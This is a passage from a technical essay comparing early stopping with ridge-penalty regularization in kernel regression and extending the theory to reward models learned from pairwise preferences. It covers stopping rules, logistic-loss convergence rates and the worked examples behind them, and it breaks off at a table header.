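The last column uses a result from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019). The paper shows that gradient flow is a form of ridge regression in which the penalty along an eigenvector is μ/(exp(tμ) − 1) instead of λ. This penalty is close to its maximum for weak patterns and close to zero for strong ones.

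In the example, gradient flow at t = 100 has 17.1 degrees of freedom, compared with 15.1 for ridge regression at λ = 0.01. Its variance is higher (0.0025 against 0.0018), but its largest squared bias for functions with ‖f*‖ ≤ 1 is lower (0.0018 against 0.0025), so the sum of the two is 0.0043 for both methods.

### At most 1.69 times the error of ridge

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow stopped at time t = 1/λ has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression with penalty λ, for every λ and every true function. The proof is short. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, let x = μ/λ. Ridge regression misses a share 1/(1 + x) of the true component and gradient flow misses e^(−x), which is never larger, so gradient flow never has more bias. It lets in more noise, because it keeps a share 1 − e^(−x) where ridge keeps x/(1 + x). The ratio of these shares peaks at 1.2985 when μ is about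 1.8λ, where gradient flow keeps 83% of a component and ridge keeps 64%. Variance depends on the squared shares, so gradient flow's variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge.

The theorem assumes that the label errors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, but it places no condition on the inputs. It covers both the error at the training inputs and the error in the coefficients of a linear model. At the training inputs, we can drop the assumption of equal variance, which yes-or-no labels violate. The inequality between the filters holds for every vector of label errors, so it also holds on average when some labels are noisier than others.

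Ali and colleagues prove the same bound for new inputs only on average over true coefficient vectors that favor no direction, and they leave open whether it holds for a fixed vector. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) have since shown in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that gradient descent's risk on new inputs stays within a constant factor of ridge regression's, even when the signal favors some directions. Their constant can exceed 1.69, and they need stronger assumptions, including features that are independent and light-tailed once rescaled to equal variance.

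In practice the gap tends to be much smaller than the bound. Ali and colleagues computed the errors of gradient flow and ridge for 500 samples with 1,000 Gaussian features. Gradient flow's error was at most 1.22 times ridge's at matching values of t and λ, and its lowest error was 0.4% above ridge's lowest.

That small deficit is due to the setting. When the true coefficients favor no direction, ridge regression with the best λ has the lowest average error of any linear method, and Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow with the best t has between 1 and 1.22 times that error. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a high-dimensional linear model, where gradient descent with a well-chosen penalty gets close to the best possible error if it runs for long enough, but early stopping alone does not. Adding momentum,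 which carries part of each step into the next, brings early stopping closer to ridge regression. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, lower the bound from 1.69 to 1.54, and the factor at the best tuning from 1.22 to 1.035.

### Why early stopping does not saturate

In the other direction, no constant bounds the ratio of ridge regression's error to gradient flow's, because ridge regression saturates when f* is very smooth. The share of a strong pattern that ridge regression misses shrinks only in proportion to λ, whereas the share gradient flow misses is exp(−tμ), which falls faster than any power of 1/t. A method's qualification is the largest q for which the missed share shrinks at least as fast as 1/(tμ)^q. It is 1 for ridge regression and infinite for gradient flow.

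We can see the effect in the example if f* consists of the first pattern alone. The best stopping time is t = 5.2, when gradient flow has learned 99.5% of the pattern and very little of anything else. Gradient flow's error is then 0.0005, less than a third of the 0.0016 that ridge regression reaches with its best λ. Ridge with λ = 1/5.2 would fit even less noise than early stopping does, but it would miss 16% of the pattern.

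For power-law eigenvalues, Wu and colleagues confirm that gradient descent attains the minimax rate at every smoothness s, while ridge regression converges more slowly than that rate once s exceeds 2. The advantage of gradient descent grows slowly with the number of labels n. With α = 1 and s = 4, the error falls as n^(−8/9) for gradient descent and as n^(−4/5) for ridge regression, so at a million labels the difference in rates alone makes the ridge error only 3.4 times as large.

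The advantage can begin as soon as s exceeds 1 when the number of input dimensions grows with n. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow would avoid this earlier saturation. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) proves that gradient flow with early stopping reaches the minimax lower bound in this setting, up to a logarithmic factor.

### A stopping time computed from the eigenvalues

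These rates require the right stopping time, which is unknown because it depends on f*. A useful benchmark is the time at which the squared bias, which falls during training, equals the variance, which rises. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, point out that the error at this time is at most twice the lowest error at any stopping time. This is because the squared bias is at least as large at any earlier time, and the variance is at least as large at any later time. The variance depends only on the eigenvalues and σ², but the bias depends on f*.

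Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, replace the unknown bias by an upper bound. They assume that ‖f*‖ ≤ 1, that σ is known, and that large label errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The step sizes must not increase, must not exceed 1 or 1/μ₁, and must add up to infinity. Their rule relies on a measure of how much noise functions in the RKHS can fit, the local empirical Rademacher complexity:

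R(ε) = √( (1/n) Σⱼ min(μⱼ, ε²) ).

Here ε is a radius, not a label error. Training ends at the last step before

R(1/√t) > 1/(2eσt),

where e = 2.718. Squaring both sides and multiplying by σ²t turns this into

(σ²/n) Σⱼ min(1, tμⱼ) > 1/(4e²t).

The sum on the left is between one and two times the degrees of freedom at time t, so the left side estimates the noise in the fit. The right side is proportional to 1/t, as is the upper bound on the squared bias when ‖f*‖ ≤ 1. The rule therefore stops training near the time when the noise would equal the squared bias in the worst case. A developer can compute this time before training starts because the formula does not contain the labels.

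In their main theorem, Raskutti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error at the training inputs is at most 4/(et) at every step up to the stopping time, so the bound tightens as training continues. At the stopping time, the error is at most 12ε̂², where ε̂ is the smallest radius with R(ε̂) ≤ ε̂²/(2eσ). For power-law eigenvalues, ε̂² is of order (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), which is the minimax rate. For a kernel with r nonzero eigenvalues, the error is of order σ²r/n, which is also optimal. They extend both rates to new inputs.

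After the stopping time, they bound the expected error from below by

(σ²/4n) Σⱼ min(1, tμⱼ).

This lower bound grows with further training, as t^(1/(2α)) for power-law eigenvalues, until the fit includes every label's noise. But the error can still fall after the rule's stopping time. In the example, the rule ends training at about t = 17, when the error is at most 0.012 for any f* with ‖f*‖ ≤ 1. The worst-case error keeps falling to 0.0042 at about t = 126, then rises to 0.026 at t = 10,000. The rule's constants are conservative, and the theorem's guarantee at t = 17 is looser still, at 0.085. The optimality result concerns how fast the error falls with n.

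Raskutti and colleagues illustrated how the error falls and then rises, using n = 100 evenly spaced inputs, noise variance 1, and the V-shaped function |x − 1/2| − 1/2. With a step size of 0.25, the error was lowest at or before about 20 iterations and then increased, both for the kernel min(x, x′) and for a much smoother Gaussian kernel.

They also compared their rule with two alternatives, using sample sizes from 10 to 300 and 10,000 simulated datasets for each size. The first was a hold-out rule, which trains on half of the data and stops when the error on the other half first rises. The second stops when Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) first rises. SURE is the training error plus 2σ²df/n, which corrects for overfitting, minus σ². Their rule had the lowest error of the three for sample sizes above 50, even though they had to estimate σ² from the data. Its error fell as n^(−2/3),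 as the theory predicts for this kernel.

The comparison favors Raskutti and colleagues' stopping rule in two ways. The true function belonged to the RKHS and satisfied the norm limit exactly, which nobody could know with real data, and they suggest that the alternatives might work better when the kernel is wrong. The hold-out rule also trained on only half the data and stopped at the first rise in a noisy error curve. Holding out a tenth of the labels and keeping the best fit from the whole run would lose less accuracy.

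### Stopping rules that watch the training error

The discrepancy principle, which dates from the 1960s, stops training once the training error has fallen to σ². If the fit equaled f*, the differences between labels and fitted values would be pure noise, with a mean square of about σ². The rule does not require a bound on ‖f*‖.

But the average squared noise in a dataset is not exactly σ². For 1,000 Gaussian errors with variance 0.25, it has a standard deviation of 0.011, more than twice the error of the best fit in the example. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, show that this fluctuation is of order n^(−1/2). They also cite a proof that, for a method that keeps or drops each pattern entirely, rules based on the raw training error cannot reach a faster rate than n^(−1/2). Averyanov and Celisse saw the problem in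 simulations with 200 labels, where the stopping time for a smooth function varied widely from one dataset to the next.

They prove that the principle is still minimax optimal if the kernel has a small, fixed number r of nonzero eigenvalues, as polynomial kernels do. The rule then needs only r components of the residual, and the fluctuation shrinks to order √r σ²/n. For other kernels, they weight each squared component by a power of its eigenvalue, so that the many components with small eigenvalues contribute less random variation. If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−β), the power has to lie between 1/(β + 1) and 1/β, so the user needs a rough idea of β.

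Another version weights each squared component by its filter factor at some later time T and stops when the weighted training error reaches σ²df/n, with df also taken at time T. Nguyen and Mücke found that training stops too soon if T is too large or too small. They require the condition to hold for a range of values of T at once, and prove that this reaches the minimax rate for every smoothness s ≥ 1 without knowing s. Finding the eigenvalues takes on the order of n³ operations, which an approximation with random features reduces to n² log n. They extend the guarantee to neural networks, but only to very wide ones that behave like kernel methods.

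All these versions need σ², which can be estimated as half the rate at which people disagree when they label the same inputs. This estimate is not very precise: with 1,000 repeated comparisons and 72% agreement, its standard error is 0.007. That is too large for the plain rule, since the best fit in the example has an error of only 0.004. The weighted rule is much less sensitive because it multiplies σ² by df/n. If df/n is 1.5%, an error of 0.007 in σ² moves the threshold by 0.0001.

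Chang and Lin (2020), in *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms*, stop training when the fitted function changes from one step to the next by less than a threshold that depends on the eigenvalues. They prove that this rule achieves optimal rates even when the smoothness of f* is unknown. The threshold contains two constants that describe the noise and a factor log⁴(16/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. That factor is over 1,000 for δ = 0.05, so a user would probably have to rescale the threshold by trial and error.

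Cross-validation does not require knowing the noise level. Its usual shortcut, generalized cross-validation, divides the training error by (1 − df/n)². *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that this estimate does not converge to the true prediction error of early-stopped gradient descent, even in a linear model with uncorrelated features of equal variance. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each label from a fit to all the others, does converge to the true error along the whole training path.

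| Stopping rule | What it needs in advance | Guarantee for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raskutti and colleagues | σ², eigenvalues, a limit on ‖f*‖ | Minimax for functions within the limit |
| SURE | σ², degrees of freedom | Raskutti and colleagues knew of none |
| Plain discrepancy principle | σ² | Minimax for kernels with few nonzero eigenvalues |
| Averyanov and Celisse | σ², eigenvalues and how fast they fall | Minimax for power-law eigenvalues |
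| Nguyen and Mücke | σ², eigenvalues | Minimax for every s from 1 upwards |
| Chang and Lin | Noise constants, eigenvalues | Minimax for every s from 1 upwards |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | Nothing, but up to n training runs | Converges to the true prediction error |

Neural networks train on small batches instead of the full dataset, which adds randomness to every step. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, analyze stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses one label at a time with a constant step size. They stop when the root-mean-square residual reaches a multiple of the noise level, and prove that the resulting coefficients are as accurate as any method can guarantee, provided f* is not too smooth. The multiple has to be safely above 1. In their simulations, a value just above 1 sometimes greatly delayed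 stopping or prevented it.

This guarantee is weaker for label noise than it may appear, because Jahn and colleagues allow any errors up to a given total size, including systematic ones. Their bound therefore depends on the noise level and does not shrink as n grows. Random label noise averages out over more labels, but a rule designed for the worst case does not use this.

### When the choice between the methods matters

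If f* is no smoother than s = 2 and the eigenvalues follow a power law, both methods attain the same rate, and tuning matters more than the choice of method. In the example, the lowest worst-case error is 0.0039 for ridge regression and 0.0042 for gradient flow. Training until t = 10,000 instead of t = 126 makes the error six times as large.

Early stopping is the better choice when most of f* lies in a few strong patterns, and ridge regression is slightly better when the signal is spread evenly over all directions. Under the conditions of Wu and colleagues, early stopping is worse than ridge by at most a constant factor, while ridge can be worse by a factor that keeps growing with n. Sonthalia and colleagues show that stopping early no longer helps once the ridge penalty is large enough, so using both at full strength brings little benefit.

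Early stopping also takes less compute to tune. A developer can save the model at intervals during one training run and compare the saved versions on held-out labels. Each value of λ requires a separate run, unless the dataset is small enough to compute the eigenvectors of K, which can be reused for every λ.

Reward models are commonly trained with a single pass through the data, which leaves less room to choose a stopping time. The number of labels limits the number of steps, so the step size has to control how closely the model fits the labels. For power-law eigenvalues, Wu and colleagues find that one pass of SGD with a well-chosen, decaying step size attains the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every f* in the RKHS. It does not attain that rate for some rougher functions outside the RKHS, because the labels run out before the model has learned enough detail.

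One pass of SGD can also be far better than either full-batch method. Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which the signal lies in a single direction with variance n^(−0.9), alongside at least n² directions with tiny variances that add up to about 1. Together, the tiny directions add about 1/n to every eigenvalue of K/n, which acts like an implicit ridge penalty that no stopping time can remove. The error of gradient descent then falls no faster than n^(−0.2), while one pass of SGD achieves log(n)/n. This cannot happen when the eigenvalues follow a power law, so whether it matters for a given model depends on how much of the total variance lies in the model's weakest directions.

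## Moving the theory from numerical targets to pairwise preferences

A preference label concerns a pair of responses, so kernel regression needs a kernel that compares pairs. The more consequential change is that the label depends on the reward through the logistic function. A flexible model trained on the logistic loss can keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by increasing its margins, which cannot happen with squared error.

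### A kernel for pairs

Let u stand for a prompt together with a response, and let r(u) be its reward. In an RKHS, the value of a function at a point is an inner product, r(u) = ⟨r, k(·, u)⟩. The margin between u and u′ is therefore

r(u) − r(u′) = ⟨r, k(·, u) − k(·, u′)⟩.

A pair acts like a single input whose feature is k(·, u) − k(·, u′). The similarity between two pairs is the inner product of their features, which multiplies out to four terms:

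k₂((u, u′), (v, v′)) = k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v).

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this kernel, called the dueling kernel, to learn rewards from comparisons. For the kernel min(x, x′), the pairs (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1) have similarity 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is the length of the overlap between the intervals from 0.3 to 0.8 and from 0.1 to 0.6. A pair's margin is the total rise of the reward across its interval, so the margins of two pairs both include the rise over their overlap.

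Swapping the responses in one pair flips the sign of the similarity, so the predicted probabilities for "A over B" and "B over A" always add up to 1. When both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, any part of k that depends only on the prompts cancels, as it should, since only margins affect preferences. The similarity of a pair with itself is k(u, u) + k(u′, u′) − 2k(u, u′). This is close to zero for two nearly identical responses, so a label on such a pair hardly changes the fit.

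Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof that the margin function has the same norm as the reward. (If the RKHS contains functions of the prompt alone, this holds for the version of the reward with the smallest norm.) A ridge penalty on the reward is therefore also a ridge penalty on the margins.

The results for squared error would now apply with k₂ in place of k if people reported noisy margins, but people report choices, and choice probabilities do not add up the way margins do. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. The probability of choosing the leader exceeds one half by 0.38 for each of the first two pairs and by 0.48 for A against C. If these excesses were differences between scores, the last would have to be 0.76, which would make the probability 1.26. Squared error with the dueling kernel would therefore try to fit choices with a function that the kernel cannot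 represent. The logistic loss avoids this problem.

### Pairs that share a prompt or a response

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and compare many of the possible pairs. Four responses give six pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations. If the responses are dissimilar and k(u, u) = 1, the pairs (A, B) and (A, C) have similarity 1, while each pair has similarity 2 with itself.

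Pairs that share a response have overlapping inputs, but their random label errors can still be independent if annotators judge each pair separately. If a developer instead derives the preferences from ratings of individual responses, a mistaken rating of A affects every pair that contains A. The errors of two rating differences that share one response have a correlation of one half.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how this changes the effective sample size for models that fit differences between numerical ratings, with several rated responses per prompt. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, the error bound contains a noise term proportional to σ²/N, where N is the number of ratings, and another term proportional to F²/Nₓ, where Nₓ is the number of prompts and F is the largest reward any candidate can assign. With four responses to each of 2,500 prompts,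 the noise averages out over 10,000 ratings, but the model must generalize from only 2,500 prompts.

Taking differences also removes any error that shifts all ratings for a prompt equally. But Lee and colleagues find that in linear models, taking differences can increase the variance, depending on how much the features of responses to the same prompt differ. The logistic results below assume independent observations, so when comparisons are grouped by prompt, the number of prompts is a safer guide to n than the number of pairs.

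### How much a label says about a margin

The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At the true margin, this equals the noise variance of the label. Estimating a pair's margin from n repeated labels therefore gives a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)).

| True margin | p | p(1 − p) | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
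|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 602 |

The imprecision at large margins matters less for predicting choices than it might seem from the last column. Overestimating a margin by 0.5 raises the predicted probability by 12 percentage points when the true margin is 0, but by only 2 when it is 3.

Near the true reward, logistic regression behaves like least squares in which each pair has the weight p(1 − p). If all pairs have similar margins, the ridge filter factor is approximately

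p(1 − p)μⱼ / (p(1 − p)μⱼ + λ).

In the example with 1,000 labels, eigenvalues 1/j² and λ = 0.01, squared error gives 15.1 degrees of freedom. The logistic loss gives 7.3 if the margins are near 0 and 2.8 if they are near 3. The same λ is therefore a stronger penalty under the logistic loss, and stronger still when the preferences are clear, so a developer cannot reuse a value of λ tuned for ratings without retuning it.

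The weights also change as the model learns. The curvature is 0.25 at the start, when the margins are zero, and falls as the margins grow, so no fixed filter describes all of training.

This loss of information does less harm when the learner can choose which pairs people compare. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study this setting and measure regret, the total reward lost by showing people inferior responses. Earlier regret bounds multiplied the leading term by 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible margin, a factor of over 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. Their algorithm increasingly chooses pairs of near-optimal responses, whose margins are near zero, so this factor affects only a lower-order term. They conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. However, the learner cannot choose the pairs when a reward model is trained on a fixed dataset.

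### Margins that grow without limit

The logistic loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. If a reward function orders every training pair as labeled, doubling all its rewards doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite rewards minimize the training loss.

A model with enough features can always reach this situation, even if many labels are wrong. If n pairs have linearly independent feature vectors, a least-squares fit can match any n labels of +1 or −1 exactly, so every margin has the same sign as its label.

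The simplest case is one pair with k₂ = 1 and a single label in favor of A. Under gradient flow from zero, the margin m satisfies m + eᵐ = t + 1 at training time t. With an added penalty of (λ/2)m², the margin converges to the value where σ(−m) = λm.

| Training time t | Margin without penalty | Predicted p | Margin with λ = 1/t | Predicted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
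| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the unpenalized margin. If the true probability is 0.69, the best possible expected loss on new labels for this pair is 0.62. The unpenalized model's expected loss is 1.43 at t = 100 and 2.86 at t = 10,000, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts one half. This loss grows slowly but without limit. Any positive λ keeps the margin finite, although a very small λ allows almost the same overconfidence.

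### Early stopping with noisy, separable labels

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also analyzed early stopping for this loss in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). Each input x is a Gaussian vector with mean zero, and its label is +1 with probability σ(xᵀw*) for unknown weights w*. If x is the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. The inputs vary in at least n directions, so a linear model can separate n training examples however they are labeled. The typical size of xᵀw* stays bounded as n grows, so the labels stay noisy.

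Wu and colleagues measure three kinds of error. The excess logistic risk is the expected loss on new labels minus that of the true weights. The calibration error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, and the zero-one error is the share of new labels that the model gets wrong. They are linked by

excess zero-one error ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic risk).

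An excess logistic risk of 0.02, for instance, guarantees that accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best possible.

They prove that, with an ideally chosen stopping time, the excess logistic risk of gradient descent goes to zero as n grows for every problem of this kind, so the predicted probabilities approach the true ones and accuracy approaches its maximum. If w* has a finite norm and the eigenvalues follow the power law j^(−2α), the excess risk falls at least as fast as n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same exponent as for squared error when the true function lies in the RKHS. Their bound for rougher functions falls more slowly and may not be sharp. With α = 1 and a true function that only just satisfies the source condition with s = 0.5, it gives n^(−1/3), whereas the minimax rate for squared error is n^(−1/2).

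The stopping time in these theorems depends on w*, which is unknown. Training stops when the training loss first falls to that of w*, or of a version of w* that keeps only its k most important components. Wu and colleagues stress that this is not a practical algorithm, and that the theorem describes gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time.

The rule resembles the discrepancy principle, but its threshold is harder to estimate. Under squared error, the threshold is the noise variance, which can be estimated from repeated labels. For pairwise preferences, it is roughly the average entropy of the labels, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If two annotators agree 72% of the time, this average is 0.45 when all pairs are equally hard, and 0.39 when annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. That range is probably too wide to locate a good stopping time, so developers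 have to rely on held-out labels.

Without early stopping, the norm of the weights goes to infinity, and their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest labeled margin for a given norm. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk then grows without bound and that the calibration error stays above a positive constant, however many labels there are. The predicted probabilities all go to 0 or 1. On a pair with p = 0.69, predicting A with certainty adds 0.31² = 0.10 to the calibration error, and predicting B with certainty adds 0.69² = 0.48.

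Shrinking all the rewards after training would correct the overconfidence but leave the direction of the weight vector unchanged. Wu and colleagues study a class of problems in which few components of the features matter and the number of feature dimensions is of order n log n, where n is the number of labeled pairs. They show that, with high probability, any model that orders all training pairs as labeled has an excess zero-one error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Such models must be trained on exponentially many labels to become accurate, while early-stopped gradient descent requires only polynomially many. The result does not cover every problem with more parameters than labels, and in some of the problems it leaves out, the converged solution predicts well.

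They illustrate the theory with a simulation of 2,000 features and 1,000 labels. The eigenvalues are 1/j², as in the running example. The first 100 components of w* are 1 and the rest are 0, so the true margins have a standard deviation of 1.3. The excess logistic risk and the excess zero-one error are both small at a suitable stopping time, and both rise once gradient descent begins to fit every label.

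### How closely early stopping follows the L2 penalty

For squared error, gradient flow at time t = 1/λ has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression. No such bound on the error is known for the logistic loss in this setting, but Wu and colleagues compare the weights themselves. Let w be the weights after training time t, and u the weights that minimize the loss plus (λ/2)‖u‖², with λ = 1/t. For small enough steps, they prove that

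‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√2.

It follows that the norm of w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of u, and that the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Both bounds hold at every stopping time and for every smooth convex loss. In the one-pair example, the norm of w is between 1.27 and 1.36 times the norm of u.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the features vary equally in all directions, two linear rewards at an angle of 45 degrees order a quarter of all pairs differently. Wu and colleagues note that their upper-bound proofs for early stopping adapt easily to the L2 penalty, so both methods prevent the failure at convergence.

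Late in training, the two solutions can come much closer. If the labels are separable and the pairs with the smallest margins span all the directions in the data, a suitable λ for each t makes the distance between w and u go to zero, even though both norms go to infinity. Without that condition, the distance can grow forever. In their counterexample, which has only two data points, it grows at least in proportion to ln ln ‖w‖, an extremely slow rate.

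### Convergence rates under the logistic loss

*Beyond Least-Squares* (Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues, 2019) proves that kernel logistic regression with a ridge penalty can learn as fast as kernel ridge regression. The proof uses self-concordance, which limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. For the logistic loss, changing a margin by z changes the curvature by a factor of at most eᶻ. Near the true reward, the loss is therefore close to quadratic.

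They bound the excess logistic risk, with high probability, by

C₁ · bias² + C₂ · df · log(2/δ)/n,

where δ sets the accepted probability of failure. The bias and the degrees of freedom have the same form as for squared error, but use eigenvalues weighted by the curvature p(1 − p) at the true reward. For s above 1 and up to 2, the best λ gives the rate n^(−2αs/(2αs+1)). This is exactly the rate of ridge regression under squared error, and it is minimax optimal there.

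The constants are much less favorable. C₁ and C₂ are at most 414 if the bias is small compared with the size of the neighborhood in which the quadratic approximation works. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues show that this condition holds for a reward with s > 1 once λ is small enough. Otherwise the bound is 256e^(6B), where B is an upper limit on the size of the true margins. For B = 3 this is about 17 billion.

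Even a constant of 414 is too large for the bound to predict an actual error. With 7.3 degrees of freedom and δ = 0.05, the noise term alone falls below 0.69, the loss of random guessing, only when n exceeds about 16,000. The theorem also requires a separate minimum sample size. It is useful because it shows how the error scales with n.

Ridge regression's saturation at s = 2 reappears in these bounds. In *Beyond Tikhonov*, Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2021) remove it by repeating the fit a few times. The first round is an ordinary penalized fit, and each later round penalizes the distance from the previous solution instead of from zero. Under squared error, q rounds leave out a share (λ/(μ + λ))^q of a pattern, so the missed part of a strong pattern shrinks much faster as λ falls. They prove that q rounds attain the optimal exponent up to s = 2q for the logistic loss as well. Two rounds are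 enough for s = 4, where the exponent with α = 1 rises from 4/5 to 8/9. The noise term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so repeating the fit indefinitely would undo the regularization.

For early stopping, the closest counterpart is a theorem by Wei, Yang and Wainwright (2018), in *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*. They analyze gradient descent on the logistic loss in an RKHS, a form of the LogitBoost algorithm. Each step changes the fitted values by a multiple of K/n times the labels minus the predicted probabilities. After T steps, the squared error of the fitted log-odds (the margins, for preference data) is at most

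C · (1/(ηmT) + δₙ²/m²),

where η is the step size, m is a lower bound on the curvature, and δₙ is a radius that depends on the kernel eigenvalues and n. The bound applies to the average of the functions from all steps, not to the last one. It stops improving after about 1/δₙ² steps. For power-law eigenvalues, the error at that point is of order n^(−2α/(2α+1)), the same as for squared error. Wei and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for logistic models in which the true function has a norm of at most 1.

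The constants are large here too. The curvature bound m has to hold for every function within a certain radius of the true one, and that radius is at least 16. With a kernel scaled to a maximum of 1, such functions can produce margins of 16, where the curvature is about 0.0000001.

The predicted number of steps worked well in simulations. Wei and colleagues used a V-shaped true function on evenly spaced inputs and stopped after (7n)^κ steps. The theory gives κ = 2/3 for their kernel, or about 80 steps for n = 100. Averaged over 40 trials, the error under this rule was close to the error at the best stopping time chosen in hindsight. The errors for κ = 1/3 and κ = 1 were much larger and appeared to fall more slowly. The theory does not supply the factor of 7, so a new problem would still require tuning.

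### What the first gradient step learns

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how early stopping protects against unevenly sampled comparisons. In their simplified model, each of K responses has its own separate reward, and all rewards start out equal. The model then predicts a probability of one half for every pair, so each win pushes a response's reward up by the same amount and each loss pushes it down by that amount. After one full-batch gradient step,

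r(a) − r(b) is proportional to (wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b).

Consider three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning its comparison. If it does, fitting the logistic loss to convergence places it infinitely far above the first. After a single training step, the first response has a net score (wins minus losses) of about 461, the third has 1 and the second has −462. The best response ranks highest because one comparison can move a reward only a little in one step.

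However, the first step does not give accurate rewards, because a response's reward depends on how often people compared it as well as how good it is. The second and third responses are equally good, but the third ends up halfway between the other two. A response that wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons also gets a higher reward than one that wins all of 100, since its wins exceed its losses by 200 rather than 100.

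The theorem describes the first step for a kernel in which different responses have no similarity. For other kernels, the first step sums the similarities between a new pair and every training pair, each with a sign that depends on the training pair's label.

Zhu and colleagues use this theorem to explain why reward models work well after one or two passes through the data, but it is at best a partial explanation. One pass through 50,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 781 steps, and after the first step the predictions are no longer all equal to one half. The theorem also leaves out what a neural network learns about one response from comparisons of others.

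### A bound for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do without a kernel. They assume that the true reward has smoothness β, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, as a function of d input variables. A fully connected network of suitable width and depth maximizes the likelihood of N comparisons. Its squared error in the reward, with the average over the available responses fixed at zero, is then of order

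N^(−β/(d+2β)),

up to logarithmic factors. A kernel method suited to functions of this smoothness attains N^(−2β/(d+2β)) under squared error, so the exponent in the deep bound is only half as large. This may reflect the proof technique more than the networks.

For β = 2 and d = 10, the bound falls as N^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. For a 4,096-dimensional input, halving it would take about 2^2050 times as many. The theorem is therefore of little use for a language model unless the reward depends on far fewer variables than the model's internal representation has dimensions.

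The bound also includes a constant that grows with the range of margins. Part of this constant is the largest possible loss divided by the smallest curvature, which is 7 if margins go up to 1, 67 if they go up to 3 and 753 if they go up to 5. Another part depends on which responses people compare. In the three-response example, where one response appears in only one of 1,001 comparisons, this part multiplies the bound by about 670. Luo and colleagues also assume the same fixed list of responses for every prompt, which does not hold for open-ended text.

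A policy that picks the response with the highest predicted reward only needs the predictions to rank the responses correctly. Luo and colleagues therefore add a margin condition that limits how often the best response and a given alternative are nearly tied. The probability that the best response beats the alternative may be within t of one half for a share of prompts no larger than a constant times t^(γ/(1−γ)), where γ is between 0 and 1. A larger γ means fewer near-ties. Under this condition, they bound the expected loss of true reward from choosing the wrong response by a constant times E^(1/(3−2γ)), where E is the squared error of the predicted reward. Without the condition, the bound is a constant times E^(1/3).

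A direct argument improves the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2. The policy picks the wrong response only if the errors in the two predicted rewards add up to at least the true gap, so the loss cannot exceed the sum of those errors. This sum averages at most √2 times √E. For E = 0.001, that is 0.045, while E^(1/3) is 0.1 before its constant. The margin condition therefore gives a faster rate only if γ > 1/2, which requires margins near zero to be rarer than slightly larger ones. At γ = 1/2, the two can be about equally common, so the share of prompts whose preference probability is within t of 1/2 can be proportional to t.

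Luo and colleagues also simulated ambiguous labels with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true choice probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the training and validation pairs. As this share rose, the resulting policies lost more reward and their results varied more. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the experiment gives pairs nearly random labels regardless of their true margin, so it shows that corrupted labels do harm, not that labels on truly close pairs do. Labels on truly close pairs carry the most information about the margin.

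### Which results carry over

The rates survive the change from numerical targets to comparisons much better than the exact formulas do.

| Part of the theory | Squared error | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
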